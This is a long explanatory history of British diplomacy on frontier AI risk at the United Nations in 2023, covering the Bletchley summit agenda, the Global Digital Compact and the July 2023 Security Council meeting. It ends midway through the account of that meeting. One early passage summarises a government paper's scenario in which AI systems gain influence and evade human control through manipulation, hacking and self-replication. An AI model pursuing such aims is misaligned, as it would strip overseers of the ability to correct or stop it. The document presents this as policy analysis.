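# How the United Kingdom raised frontier AI risk at the United Nations, 2023–2024

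## Frontier AI, the Bletchley agenda and the three UN forums

In 2023 the British government made the risks of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems a subject of its foreign policy. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, called an international summit on AI safety, which met at Bletchley Park that November. His ministers raised the same risks at the United Nations. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, chaired a Security Council meeting on AI in July 2023, and Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, devoted most of Britain's address to the General Assembly to AI that September. In 2024 UN member states negotiated the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology. A Labour government took office in Britain before the talks ended.

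The "Bletchley agenda" was the programme ministers were promoting: a summit on frontier AI safety, state testing of AI models, and a shared scientific assessment of the risks. Its most disputed idea was that people might lose control of AI systems altogether. Following that idea through the UN requires care with the word "control", which speakers there use in more than one sense, and some knowledge of what a UN meeting can decide.

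### What the government meant by frontier AI

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a short guide to the event, defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. The government's discussion paper *Frontier AI* (October 2023) gave as examples the large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text) behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. The definition excluded AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because it does only one kind of task. The summit still covered a few narrow systems with dangerous abilities, such as models for bioengineering.

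The generality of frontier AI mattered because it makes harm hard to foresee. Developers can predict fairly well how much better a larger model will get at guessing the next word, but they cannot reliably predict which new skills will come with that improvement. Users have often found abilities that testing before release missed. Much of the British case for state testing rested on this difficulty in predicting what models can do.

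Others defined frontier AI differently. *Frontier AI Regulation*, from the think tank the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines a frontier model as one that could have abilities sufficient to severely threaten public safety, for instance by designing chemical weapons or evading human control. Four AI companies that formed an industry body in July 2023 reserved the term for models that exceed any already in existence. Critics found this convenient for the companies, since it excluded their current products. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, dismissed "frontier model" as "an undefinable moving-target term", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. The British wording, "match or exceed", avoids part of this complaint because it includes the best models already on sale. But the category still moves, since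 a model can drop out when newer ones overtake it, without becoming any less dangerous.

### Misuse, accident and misalignment

In *Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden's speech to the UN General Assembly*, Dowden (2023) traced the main risks of frontier AI to "misuse, misadventure, or misalignment with human objectives", but did not define these three terms.

Misuse is when someone sets out to do harm and an AI system helps, for example by planning a cyberattack or troubleshooting work on a biological weapon. In the discussion paper, officials wrote that as of 2023 models saved skilled hackers time but gave others limited help because they so often made things up. On biology, the officials could not say whether a model added anything to what a web search already offered, since no study had yet controlled for that.

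Misadventure means accidental harm from a system that fails or that people trust too much. Misalignment means that a system pursues aims other than those its makers or users intended. Officials blurred the distinction by counting as misaligned both recommendation algorithms that push extremist material and medical algorithms that misdiagnose patients, though most people would call a misdiagnosis an accident. They also called biased output a kind of alignment problem. When a British minister spoke of misalignment, the word could therefore cover anything from faulty hospital software to a machine working against its owners, and listeners who agreed could reasonably differ about how much they were accepting.

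For the summit, the government cut its list of risks to misuse and loss of control. Accidents remained only in its general definition of AI safety, which covers harms that "could be deliberate or accidental". The guide describes loss of control only as dangers arising from advanced systems whose makers would want them "aligned with our values and intentions", and does not explain how anyone would lose control.

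### How people might lose control of an AI system

The discussion paper gives a two-part explanation. The first part describes a gradual process. Firms and public bodies hand decisions to AI systems because the systems are cheaper or work better, and competitors do the same. The economy then comes to depend on these systems, and taking the decisions back becomes expensive and risky. This can happen without anyone intending it. Officials compared it to climate change, which many people recognise as a problem but still find hard to stop.

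In the second part, the system itself acts to gain influence and reduce human control. Officials wrote that it would need both a disposition to do so and the ability to succeed against people trying to prevent it. The disposition could come from deliberate misuse, for instance if a bad actor gave a system the goal of preserving itself, or from misalignment, since many unintended goals are easier to reach if nobody can interfere.

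The officials reported only early signs of the abilities they listed, which were manipulation, hacking and autonomous replication (a system copying and sustaining itself online). In one online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from an opinionated language model, and afterwards they agreed with its opinion considerably more often. No system in 2023 could replicate autonomously, though AI agents (models set up to carry out long tasks by themselves) completed some of the steps involved.

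The paper carries a disclaimer that it is not government policy, and it records disagreement among experts. Many think catastrophic loss of control is very unlikely, some think the subject distracts from present harms, and others regard permanent, catastrophic loss of control as a real possibility. They disagree partly about whether highly capable general-purpose agents will arrive soon or at all, and partly about whether anyone can usefully judge such scenarios in advance. Officials described catastrophic loss of control in the paper as "hypothetical and hotly disputed", which is much more tentative than some of the speeches suggested.

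UN diplomats already used the phrase "human control" in a different sense, in discussions of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision. A group of government experts discusses these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on both AI risk and autonomous weapons, noted in its newsletter that the group finished its first session of 2023 on 10 March. It also reported that Spain, Portugal and Andorra had joined 33 Latin American and Caribbean states in calling for legally binding rules.

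The question there is whether a person must make, or at least supervise, the decision to use force. A weapon can lack that human control while working exactly as designed, because a commander has chosen to leave the decision to the machine. Loss of control means that people want to direct, correct or stop a system and cannot. The two issues overlap. An army that delegates more and more decisions to software is an instance of gradual loss of control, and officials wrote that a loss of control would become catastrophic only if AI systems held some power over, for example, military or financial systems. But a delegate who asks for human control over weapons has not necessarily endorsed Britain's concern about frontier AI, so the count of Britain's supporters at the UN depends a good deal on keeping the two issues separate.

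### From the pause letter to the summit announcement

None of this vocabulary was prominent in *The UK's International Technology Strategy*, which the Foreign Office and the technology department published on 22 March 2023. The strategy listed AI first among five critical technologies and presented technology mainly as a contest between liberal and authoritarian states. It committed Britain to four principles, that technology should be open, responsible, secure and resilient, and Cleverly later used them in the Security Council.

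A week later, on 29 March, came the domestic policy. In the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper (a formal statement of intended policy), ministers set out five principles:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress

Existing regulators were to apply these principles within their own sectors. Ministers planned no new AI regulator and, at first, no new legislation, arguing that early rules would burden business. They expected to give regulators a legal duty to have regard to the principles later, but left open the option of never doing so. In *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023) saw merits in leaving each sector to people who know it. They also warned that the government's wish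 to promote innovation by weakening checks would undermine the scheme, and that this risk was highest for general-purpose systems that affect many sectors at once. Frontier AI systems are of this kind. Britain would go to the UN with a strong interest in the dangers of frontier models but no domestic statute written for them.

On the day the white paper came out, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter with a much more drastic proposal. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories did not do so quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Its signatories asked, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" They also wanted regulators dedicated to AI, independent audits and official tracking of large computing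 facilities. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures.

The letter's signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, and their concerns differed. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk and prominent computer scientists call for a halt* (2023), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus signed but disagreed with colleagues who expected machines to improve themselves beyond human control. He worried about "mediocre AI" in the hands of criminals and terrorists. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, liked the idea of a pause but found the letter vague and its treatment of regulation unserious.

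The next appeal, published on 30 May by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, was a single sentence stating that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement calls for no particular policy, which must have made it easier for company heads to support and for a government to quote.

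Sunak had met the chiefs of those same three companies in Downing Street in May. On 7 June, the day he was to meet President Biden in Washington, he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety in the autumn. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* cited the warning in the experts' May statement, issued the week before, and said that the foreign secretary would convene a Security Council briefing on AI in July. The March letter had less influence on ministers, and in September Dowden told the Assembly that nobody could hold the technology back. The announcement also reflected commercial hopes, dwelling on the 50,000 people employed in British AI and a new European headquarters for Palantir, an American data company.

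By then the government also had an expert taskforce with £100 million behind it. Its stated purpose in June was to help "build and adopt the next generation of safe AI", which sounds at least as much like industrial policy as like safety. Officials first called it the Foundation Model Taskforce, after the large general models on which developers build other products, and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That month Dowden described its work as external "red-teaming", in which outsiders attack a model to find its weaknesses. After the summit, ministers made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

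### What each UN forum can produce

The UN was never central to Britain's plan. On 29 June, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a House of Commons debate, the technology minister Paul Scully (2023) named it among the bodies whose work the summit would build on, together with the G7 group of rich democracies and the OECD, the rich countries' economic organisation. A similar list in the summit guide that autumn left out the UN. The guide also set out plans for about 100 participants at Bletchley, from a small number of countries, whereas the UN has 193 member states. The UK government meant to leave bias, misinformation and job losses to existing international processes and to each country's own policies. Britain wanted the UN to provide a wider audience, and it had three ways to reach one there.

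The Security Council is the smallest of the three forums and has the most power. Five of its fifteen members are permanent: Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, all member states agree to carry out the Council's decisions, so it can bind states that had no say in them. It needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member to adopt a resolution. A resolution that only urges or invites states to act does not bind them.

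The Security Council presidency passes to another member each month, in English alphabetical order, which brings it to Britain roughly every fifteen months. The president may choose a theme for a meeting, circulate a concept note beforehand with the questions to discuss, and invite outside speakers to open the session. Members then read out statements. If all fifteen agree, the president can issue a formal statement on the Council's behalf. Often members don't agree on a text, and the meeting produces only a transcript.

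Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a forecast from an independent group that follows the Council, predicted that Britain's meeting would produce no outcome and described it as part of a wider British campaign on AI. It also expected the meeting to be the Council's first formal one on AI alone, though the Council had held meetings on cybersecurity in 2021, on technology in peacekeeping later that year and on technology and security in 2022. The Council is the only UN body that can impose obligations on every state, but as far as the forecast shows, Britain did not ask it to impose any.

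The General Assembly's general debate is open to every member state and, despite its name, involves little debate. Each September, presidents, prime ministers and other ministers take turns speaking about whatever their governments choose. They do not vote or agree a text. A speech there puts a national position on record and may attract some press coverage, as when the Associated Press' *Britain uses UN speech* presented Dowden's appearance as a bid to lead the world's response to AI. Other governments can ignore a speech without consequence, and their silence is poor evidence of either agreement or dissent.

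The Assembly can also negotiate a text, as it did for the Global Digital Compact. Its president appoints two ambassadors as co-facilitators, usually one from a richer and one from a poorer country. They hold consultations, write a first draft, collect objections and revise the text until they judge that the members will accept it. The Assembly then adopts it, by consensus if possible. On most matters the result is a recommendation, with political weight but no legal force. Negotiations can instead produce a treaty, which binds only the states that ratify it, but the Compact was not meant to be one.

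In such a process, a sentence can be blocked by any group of states large or stubborn enough to threaten consensus, and delegations trade one sentence for another. An idea can drop out because states reject it, or because nobody cared enough to defend it when the co-facilitators shortened the draft. The successive drafts show when a phrase disappeared, but they seldom show which of those reasons applied.

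## April to July 2023: the first British papers for the UN

On 28 April 2023 the British government sent the UN its views on what the Global Digital Compact should contain. On 14 July its ambassador in New York submitted the concept note for the Security Council's meeting on AI. The two papers share some nearly identical sentences, but there is little overlap in the dangers of AI they cover.

### The submission to the Global Digital Compact

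The president of the General Assembly appointed Rwanda and Sweden as the Compact's co-facilitators in January 2023, according to Security Council Report, and the UN asked for views on what the Compact should include. The UK government responded with its *Contribution to the Global Digital Compact* (2023), a fifteen-page paper that covers AI on page fourteen.

Human rights come up throughout the text. Officials wanted the Compact to confirm that people have the same rights online as offline. They objected to governments that shut down the internet, arrest people for what they post or use surveillance technology against journalists and political opponents. A separate section deals with women and girls, who have poorer access to technology and suffer more abuse when they use it.

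On internet governance, officials defended the existing arrangement, in which engineers, companies, campaign groups and governments share the work. The bodies involved include ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, and the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting that discusses policy and by design takes no decisions. The officials wanted the Compact to respect these bodies' mandates, and suggested that a group with members from outside government might help to draft the Compact.

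Connectivity was the other large theme, since 2.7 billion people were still offline. Officials recommended small local providers and community networks for places where big operators cannot make money. They also recommended better use of universal service funds, through which governments subsidise access.

Officials also asked that the Compact "avoid creating new structures", because the UN landscape was already crowded and another body would draw effort away from carrying out existing commitments. They repeated the point in the section on data, where they opposed any new UN institutions. They did propose a pilot hub through which the UN would share datasets with verified researchers, so their objection seems to have been to bodies that would debate or set rules. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, however, suggested an annual Digital Cooperation Forum to follow up on the agreement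 in his policy brief for the Compact, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General issues policy brief for Global Digital Compact*.

### What officials wrote about AI in April

The AI section of the British submission opens with benefits such as faster medical research, better diagnosis and improved climate science. Officials wrote that creating "an enabling environment for innovation" is "a societal imperative", but that innovation should be responsible and needs safeguards for human rights, security, sustainability and democratic values. They then summarised the previous month's white paper, which set out five principles and relied on existing regulators.

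Officials made ten recommendations, most of them about spreading AI's benefits, training people and sharing good practice. On risk, they recommended a proportionate approach that manages dangers in the specific setting where people use AI, with "particular emphasis" on bias and discrimination.

The submission does not mention frontier AI, catastrophic risk, extinction or loss of control. Nor does it discuss general-purpose models, five months after ChatGPT had made them famous. Officials came closest when they noted that AI has "potential dual use applications", meaning that the same system can serve peaceful and harmful ends. They also wanted countries to share tools for measuring how trustworthy an AI system is, to help organisations check that their products met regulatory requirements and respected human rights. This was a little like the state testing that ministers promoted later that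 year, but officials did not propose that governments examine the most powerful models for dangerous abilities.

The UK government had already named such risks in its white paper, which promised a central risk function, a team in Whitehall that would track dangers no single regulator covered. The team was to monitor risks of "high impact but low probability", such as "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence" (a hypothetical system able to match people at most intellectual work) and risks to biosecurity. The submission to the UN describes the same central risk function, but only as a way to "identify emerging risks and opportunities". It omits the examples, perhaps only to save space, since in the white paper they appear only in an explanatory box deep inside a long document. Even so, existential risk was at that point something for civil servants to monitor at home, and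 Britain was not yet raising it with other governments in this forum.

The white paper's approach to AI also left little room for the subject. It treated harm as a result of how an organisation such as a bank or a hospital uses a system, so the natural response was to regulate banks and hospitals. A general model that could help any user design a pathogen does not fit this approach well, because the danger exists before anyone has settled on a use. In the white paper, officials partly acknowledged this difficulty by writing that researchers had reached no consensus on how foundation models work, what risks they pose or even what they can do. They left that admission out of the UN submission as well.

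Officials also asked for the Compact to leave out lethal autonomous weapons, which the UN's group of government experts was already discussing. They wanted cyber security kept out too, and dealt with in other UN talks, including those on a cybercrime convention. Both requests were consistent with their dislike of duplication. So in April Britain was trying to keep the AI topics closest to war and peace out of the one UN text on digital technology then under negotiation.

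### From Downing Street to the Council presidency

Sunak met the AI company heads in Downing Street on 24 May, less than four weeks after the submission. Their joint statement listed the risks they had discussed, "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", according to The National (2023). The Compact's session on AI in New York was scheduled for the following day. In their invitation, the co-facilitators Eneström and Gatete (2023) asked how governments could move "from principles to practical measures" to guide the use of AI "in different contexts". That question matched the British paper of April well but had little to do with what the prime minister had discussed the evening before.

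The experts' statement on extinction and Sunak's announcement of the summit followed within a fortnight. In June Guterres called the alarm over the most advanced AI "deafening" and said it was loudest from the people developing it, according to Newsday's *UN council to hold first meeting on potential threats of artificial intelligence* (2023). He said scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war. He planned to appoint an advisory board in September and was open to a new UN agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has some regulatory powers. Such an agency would have been much larger than any new structure Britain had been worrying about in April.

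On 27 June, James Kariuki, Britain's deputy ambassador to the UN, gave the fullest account of Britain's plans for the Security Council in an interview for PassBlue's *The UK Is Angling for Global Oversight of AI Through the UN* (2023). Britain's previous presidency, fifteen months earlier, had concentrated on sexual violence in conflict and Covid-19 in war zones. Kariuki said this one would address "the greatest threats to global peace and security of today and tomorrow". The present threat was Russia's war in Ukraine. Britain also wanted to "rally international cooperation around future technologies", and Cleverly would chair a meeting on AI.

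Kariuki had modest aims for that meeting. He wanted "a serious discussion on the opportunities and risks of AI" and on how countries could work together to promote its safe and responsible use. In the published interview, which PassBlue edited for length, he did not mention extinction, frontier models or people losing control, and most of the questions were about Russia and Sudan. The headline's "global oversight" goes well beyond anything he is quoted as wanting. A Council discussion is compatible with April's request for no new structures, and Kariuki did not endorse the watchdog that Guterres favoured.

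The interview helps to explain why AI appeared in a British paper on peace and security so soon after officials had treated it mainly as a matter of innovation and fairness. Britain could choose themes for its month as president of the Security Council, but they had to bear on international security. Officials writing for the Council therefore had to describe AI as a possible threat, which they had not had to do in a paper about the digital economy and human rights.

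The change of forum does not fully explain why British officials raised a danger to humanity as a whole in July, since they could have filled a Security Council paper with cyberattacks and disinformation. The Downing Street meeting, the experts' statement and the coming summit probably mattered more, judging by the sequence of dates, though none of the British documents states the connection. Ambition also played a part. Britain "has been seeking a global leadership role in AI regulation", according to Inquirer's *UN Security Council to hold first talks on AI risks*, which carried a Reuters report. Security Council Report's *Overview* (2023) noted that British officials also wanted to carry forward the discussions at the AI World Congress, a two-day conference that London had hosted at the end of June.

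Barbara Woodward, the British ambassador, presented the plan to journalists on 3 July. She said humanity stood "on the precipice of this gigantic technological leap forward" and no country could manage it alone. The United Nations' *Press Conference by Security Council President on Programme of Work for July* summarises her answers. When a journalist asked for more detail on the AI meeting, she spoke first of the technology's enormous potential and then raised the risks herself. She added that it was not difficult to imagine what would happen if nobody regulated autonomous weapons, or if AI were in control of nuclear weapons.

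Both of Woodward's examples concern human control over weapons, since in each a government would have chosen to hand over the decision. The second comes closer to loss of control, because a system in charge of nuclear weapons might then act in ways its owners could not stop, but Woodward did not raise that possibility. Nine weeks earlier, Britain had asked the Compact's negotiators not to address autonomous weapons.

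### The concept note

The paper that framed the meeting is annexed to Woodward's (2023) *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative*. The letter, UN document S/2023/528, has a distribution date of 17 July, the day before the meeting. Delegations may have seen a draft earlier, but if they had not, few had time to clear a new position with their capitals.

The paper begins by describing the technology, which the April submission did not do. Officials explained what foundation models and large language models are, and described a shift from AI built for specific tasks to models that can do many kinds of work. They also quoted a Bloomberg forecast that the market for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) would grow from $40 billion in 2022 to $1.3 trillion by 2032.

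The note next has five paragraphs on opportunities, compared with four on risks. AI might give earlier warning of conflicts, flag ceasefire breaches as they happen and make mine clearance more accurate. Mediators could use it to consult large numbers of people in their own dialects. The note describes Project Jetson, the UN refugee agency's attempt to forecast where people will have to flee so that aid can be ready. Officials also thought AI could help monitor sanctions and check compliance with rules against the spread of weapons. They ended with its uses in development, such as drug discovery, weather prediction and personalised teaching.

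Officials began the section on risks by writing that "many leading experts" had warned that "more general AI technologies", which were "as yet undeveloped", could "endanger humanity". They gave the warning one sentence and did not explain how the danger might come about.

The next sentence defines "AI frontier risks" as those that come with "new capabilities enabled by the most recent advances". The risks listed are biosecurity, the misuse of advanced systems for cyberattacks, the effect of disinformation on democracy, and the design of weapons of mass destruction. The list doesn't include loss of control or misalignment. Nearly all the items are things people might do with AI to harm others, though false information can also spread without anyone meaning harm.

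The two sentences also refer to different AI systems, with the danger to humanity coming from systems that did not yet exist and the frontier risks from recent ones. A diplomat reading quickly could confuse the two, but the note never includes a threat from uncontrollable AI among the frontier risks for the Council to consider.

Officials may, however, have meant the list as a set of examples. Their verb for the range of risks, "stretches", suggests a spectrum, and "endanger humanity" is vague enough to include machines that escape human direction. The concept note is therefore poor evidence that Britain dismissed loss of control in July, but it does show that Britain did not put the idea to the Council in writing. A delegation that prepared its statement from the note would have had no reason to take a position on loss of control.

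Later in the risks section, officials warned that "malign actors" could hijack an unsecured AI system and shut it down or manipulate it. The rightful owner would then lose control to somebody else. Better computer security would help against that, but it would do little about a system that pursues aims nobody chose. Officials also asked developers to build in protection against "unintentional" acts, which include accidents, as well as malicious ones.

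The paper gives disinformation more space than any other danger. Officials feared that faked video and audio could influence elections or turn people against UN peacekeepers, and cited a 2022 survey in which nearly half of peacekeepers said false information severely hindered their work and threatened their safety. They expected AI to change the nature of armed conflict and worsen some existing dangers, including cyberattacks. They did not mention autonomous weapons, although Woodward had used them as an example eleven days earlier. They also left out bias and discrimination, the AI risks that officials had stressed most in April.

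The note's section on the Council's role is cautious. Members can "champion the transformative potential" of AI, give experts a platform, affirm the importance of cooperation and consider how to manage risks. The most specific suggestion is that they take account of AI in "relevant mandates and resolutions", which, for example, tell peacekeeping missions what to do. Officials did not propose a resolution, a formal statement or a new body. The section does not mention the coming summit, state testing of models or a shared scientific assessment, so at least on paper, Britain was not yet asking for support for the Bletchley agenda in New York.

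The UK government's press release of 18 July, *Foreign Secretary to call for international cooperation to manage the global implications*, gave more detail about the summit. It presented the Council meeting as a step towards the summit, which it described as considering risks "particularly at the frontier of the technology". It also put the AI sector's contribution to the British economy at £3.7 billion. The previous day's release, *Foreign Secretary to focus on AI and Russia during UN presidency*, had promised only that Cleverly would call for international dialogue on the risks and opportunities.

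Officials closed the section on the Council's role with wording from their April text. They reused the sentence that calls an enabling environment for innovation a societal imperative, and the reminder that innovation should be responsible. In April, the British approach was meant to build "public trust" and "business confidence" and so encourage people to adopt AI. In July, officials dropped "business confidence" and wrote that adoption was to be "safe and responsible" and to advance the UN's development goals. They had kept their argument about growth but adapted it for a wider audience.

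The note ends with three guiding questions for members: how the Council could promote safe and responsible AI while seizing its opportunities for development, how the UN could use AI in its own peace work and protect peacekeepers from its effects, and how the Council could watch for and prevent the risk that AI makes conflicts worse. Members could answer all three fully without mentioning the most capable models.

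Security Council Report published its preview on 17 July. It repeated the opportunities, the questions and the risks of misuse, but left out the sentence about endangering humanity. It expected some members to raise surveillance and others to raise the technological gap between rich and poor countries. It also predicted that members would probably disagree about whether the Security Council was the right place to discuss AI.

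### The choice of briefers

Kariuki had promised two AI experts alongside Guterres. On 2 July Security Council Report named them as Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, and Kai-Fu Lee, co-founder of Sinovation Ventures, a Chinese venture-capital firm. A day later, Security Council Report's *Programme of Work for July 2023* (2023) did not include the experts' names, and PassBlue reported that no names were public. By 14 July the concept note instead listed Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic, and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

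Nobody involved publicly explained the change of briefers. Security Council Report printed the new names without comment. Clark (2023), in *AI Safety and Corporate Power*, called the invitation "a huge honor" and did not mention Hassabis. The first two people named may not have accepted, since Security Council Report had called them only "anticipated" briefers.

Like the old pair, the new one had one speaker from a leading Western AI company and one from China, a permanent member of the Council. Hassabis and Clark came from companies with similar positions in the British debate. Hassabis and Dario Amodei, Clark's chief executive, had both attended Sunak's meeting in May and signed the statement on extinction. The change on the Chinese side was larger, because a professor at a state research academy replaced an investor. The UK government pointed out in its press release that Zeng was also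 co-director of the China-UK Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance.

Cleverly opened the meeting on 18 July, invited Clark and Zeng to take part, and drew members' attention to the concept note, according to the verbatim record (UN Security Council, *Maintenance of international peace and security*, 2023).

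## 18 July 2023: the Security Council meeting chaired by James Cleverly

### How the meeting ran

The meeting ran from 10.05 a.m. to 12.15 p.m., forty minutes longer than the UK government had announced. Guterres, Clark and Zeng briefed the Council first, then Cleverly spoke for Britain, followed by the other fourteen members. Japan, Mozambique and the United Arab Emirates sent junior ministers, and diplomats based in New York spoke for the other eleven. The verbatim record therefore gives the views of fifteen of the 193 UN member governments.

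Cleverly chaired only part of the meeting. The cover of the official record lists both him and Woodward as president but does not show when they changed places. In Diplo Foundation's *UNSC meeting*, a transcript made by software, Brazil's ambassador first addresses "Mr. President" and switches to "Madam President" partway through the speech. A machine transcript is weak evidence by itself, but Albania's ambassador also thanks a "Madam President" in the official record. Cleverly probably chaired for the briefers, China and the United States, and Woodward for the last eight members. Russia spoke last and criticised the British concept note. Woodward thanked the speakers and closed the meeting without answering the criticism.

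The Council took no vote and issued no statement, and nobody had expected it to.

### What Cleverly said

Cleverly's statement was about 500 words long. He began with AI's benefits, from medical discoveries to higher productivity, and said the likely gains for humankind were immense. He then told members that they were meeting because AI would affect the Council's work.

He gave several reasons. AI could strengthen or upset strategic stability, roughly a balance in which no nuclear power sees an advantage in striking first. It challenged assumptions about defence and deterrence, and raised moral questions about who is accountable for lethal decisions on the battlefield. It was already changing the speed, scale and spread of disinformation, harming democracy. It could help states and armed groups acquire weapons of mass destruction, though it might also help prevent this.

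Cleverly gave no examples of these dangers and described only disinformation as already present. Each danger comes from what people do with AI, or from how governments and armies respond to it.

The statement was narrower than the concept note. Cleverly left out cyberattacks, which officials had listed among the frontier risks, and the experts' warning that more general AI could "endanger humanity". The closest he came to this warning was saying that AI companies would have to work with governments to "minimize the risks to humanity", without describing those risks. He did not use the word "frontier", although it appeared in the government's press release that day.

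Britain's vision rested on four "irreducible" principles, which he took from the technology strategy of March and adapted to AI:

- open: AI should support freedom and democracy
- responsible: it should be consistent with the rule of law and human rights
- secure: it should be "safe and predictable by design", and protect property rights, privacy and national security
- resilient: the public should be able to trust it, and critical systems need protection

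Cleverly came closest to the idea of losing control of AI with the phrase "safe and predictable by design". It puts the duty on developers before anyone uses the system, and a system that pursued aims nobody chose would clearly not meet that standard. But predictability is different from control. A chess program can surprise its own programmer with every move and still be switched off. A system might also behave exactly as its makers expect and become too important to the economy for anyone to stop it, the gradual process that British officials described in their discussion paper that October. He went straight on to property rights and privacy, so a listener had little reason to take the phrase as a warning about uncontrollable machines.

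Cleverly did not warn the Council about misalignment. *United Nations Security Council session on Artificial Intelligence*, the text that the government published the same day, is nearly identical to his speech and also omits the subject, so he did not simply run out of time. None of the British documents gives a reason. Officials may have thought the idea too speculative for a body that deals with wars, or too contested among experts to present as a national position. Two months later, Dowden told the UN about "misalignment with human objectives".

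Cleverly named eight existing bodies and processes that Britain wanted to build on, including UNESCO, the G20, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima Process, a set of talks on generative AI that Japan had started that year. He did not mention the Global Digital Compact. Guterres had just proposed a new UN body for AI, and Cleverly did not respond to the proposal, though his call to "shape the global governance of transformative technologies" could be taken as sympathy for it. In April British officials had asked that no new structures be created, and he did not withdraw that request.

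He then announced that Britain would bring world leaders together at a summit in the autumn to consider AI's risks and decide how "coordinated action" could reduce them. He justified this by citing Britain's many AI developers and safety researchers. He also said that "the widest coalition of international actors" must take part, though the summit that followed was invitation-only. He made no specific request of the Council.

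Cleverly closed by calling for "global unity on essential principles". China and Russia were unlikely to accept his first principle, that AI should support democracy, in the sense he intended.

### Guterres on existential risk and a new UN body

The three briefers had already gone further than Cleverly did, in different directions.

Guterres spent the most time on misuse. He warned that terrorists, criminals or states could use AI to cause death and destruction on an "unimaginable scale", and said that AI-enabled cyberattacks were already hitting critical infrastructure and the UN's own peacekeeping and aid operations. He also raised dangers that don't depend on malicious use, including malfunctioning systems and unforeseen effects that create security risks. His example was social media, which was built to connect people and is now used to undermine elections and incite violence.

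UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the creators of generative AI had themselves warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks", and that governments would fail present and future generations if they did nothing. He did not explain how such a catastrophe might happen, so his remarks could apply equally to a machine beyond human control or an engineered plague. He also called AI a long-term global risk of the kind that the UN Charter, which speaks of protecting "succeeding generations", obliges the organisation to address. Cleverly made no comparable claim.

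In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) welcomed calls from "some Member States" for a new UN entity to help govern AI. He offered as models the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research. He did not choose among them. The entity's tasks would include monitoring, pooling expertise that governments lacked and supporting research. As a first step, his advisory board would report on options by the end of the year.

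He acknowledged the obstacles, saying that powerful models were already in public hands, that AI tools could cross borders almost without trace, and that private companies led the field to a degree with few parallels in other strategic technologies. These are strong reasons to doubt that an inspection agency like the one for nuclear material, whose inspectors can count and seal uranium, could work for AI.

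Much of the rest concerned weapons. Guterres wanted states to finish negotiating by 2026 a legally binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot comply with the laws of war. He also asked for agreement that humans should never give up control over nuclear weapons. Cleverly, representing a nuclear power, spoke about half an hour later and did not address this point, although Woodward had raised AI and nuclear weapons with journalists two weeks before.

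### Clark on systems that nobody fully understands

Clark mainly argued that governments should not leave the development of AI to companies, including his own. Companies had the computers, data and money, so they would probably keep setting its direction. He saw two sources of danger. One was misuse, since a system that helps people understand biology may also help them make biological weapons. The other was the systems' unpredictability, together with the small number of firms developing them.

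He compared AI development to building engines "without understanding the science of combustion". Users find abilities the developers never anticipated, and some will be harmful. He thought chaotic or unpredictable behaviour by the system itself was an even harder problem, because subtle faults may appear only after release.

Britain's third principle asked for AI systems that were predictable by design, which was not scientifically possible in 2023 if developers did not understand their own systems. Clark did not make this criticism, and he probably saw Britain as an ally. He suggested testing the systems as a partial answer.

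To explain why, he asked members to think of AI as a kind of human labour that anyone can buy and that becomes cheaper and more capable over time. People who join the emergency services or the armed forces must pass demanding tests, and he saw no reason to treat AI differently. But there were no standards, or even agreed good practice, for testing frontier systems for discrimination, misuse or safety. Without them, governments could not hold developers to account, and companies would always know more than their regulators. He warned of "regulatory capture", in which an industry comes to control the officials who are meant to oversee it.

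Clark also said that any policy that began with grand ideas but lacked good measurement would fail. This may have sounded like a rebuke to Guterres, who had proposed a new global institution minutes earlier, though Clark didn't mention the proposal. Britain was closer to Clark's position, since ministers were promoting government testing of AI at home. But Cleverly didn't mention testing in his statement, and Clark, speaking for an American company, made the case for it to the Council.

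Clark didn't mention extinction or loss of control, although his chief executive had signed the experts' statement on extinction in May.

### Zeng on human extinction

Zeng gave the bluntest warning, which he described as his personal view. He began by saying that current AI systems, including generative ones, only seemed intelligent and had no real understanding, so nobody should trust them to make decisions for people. He objected to chatbots that write "I think", because he said there is no "I" inside them.

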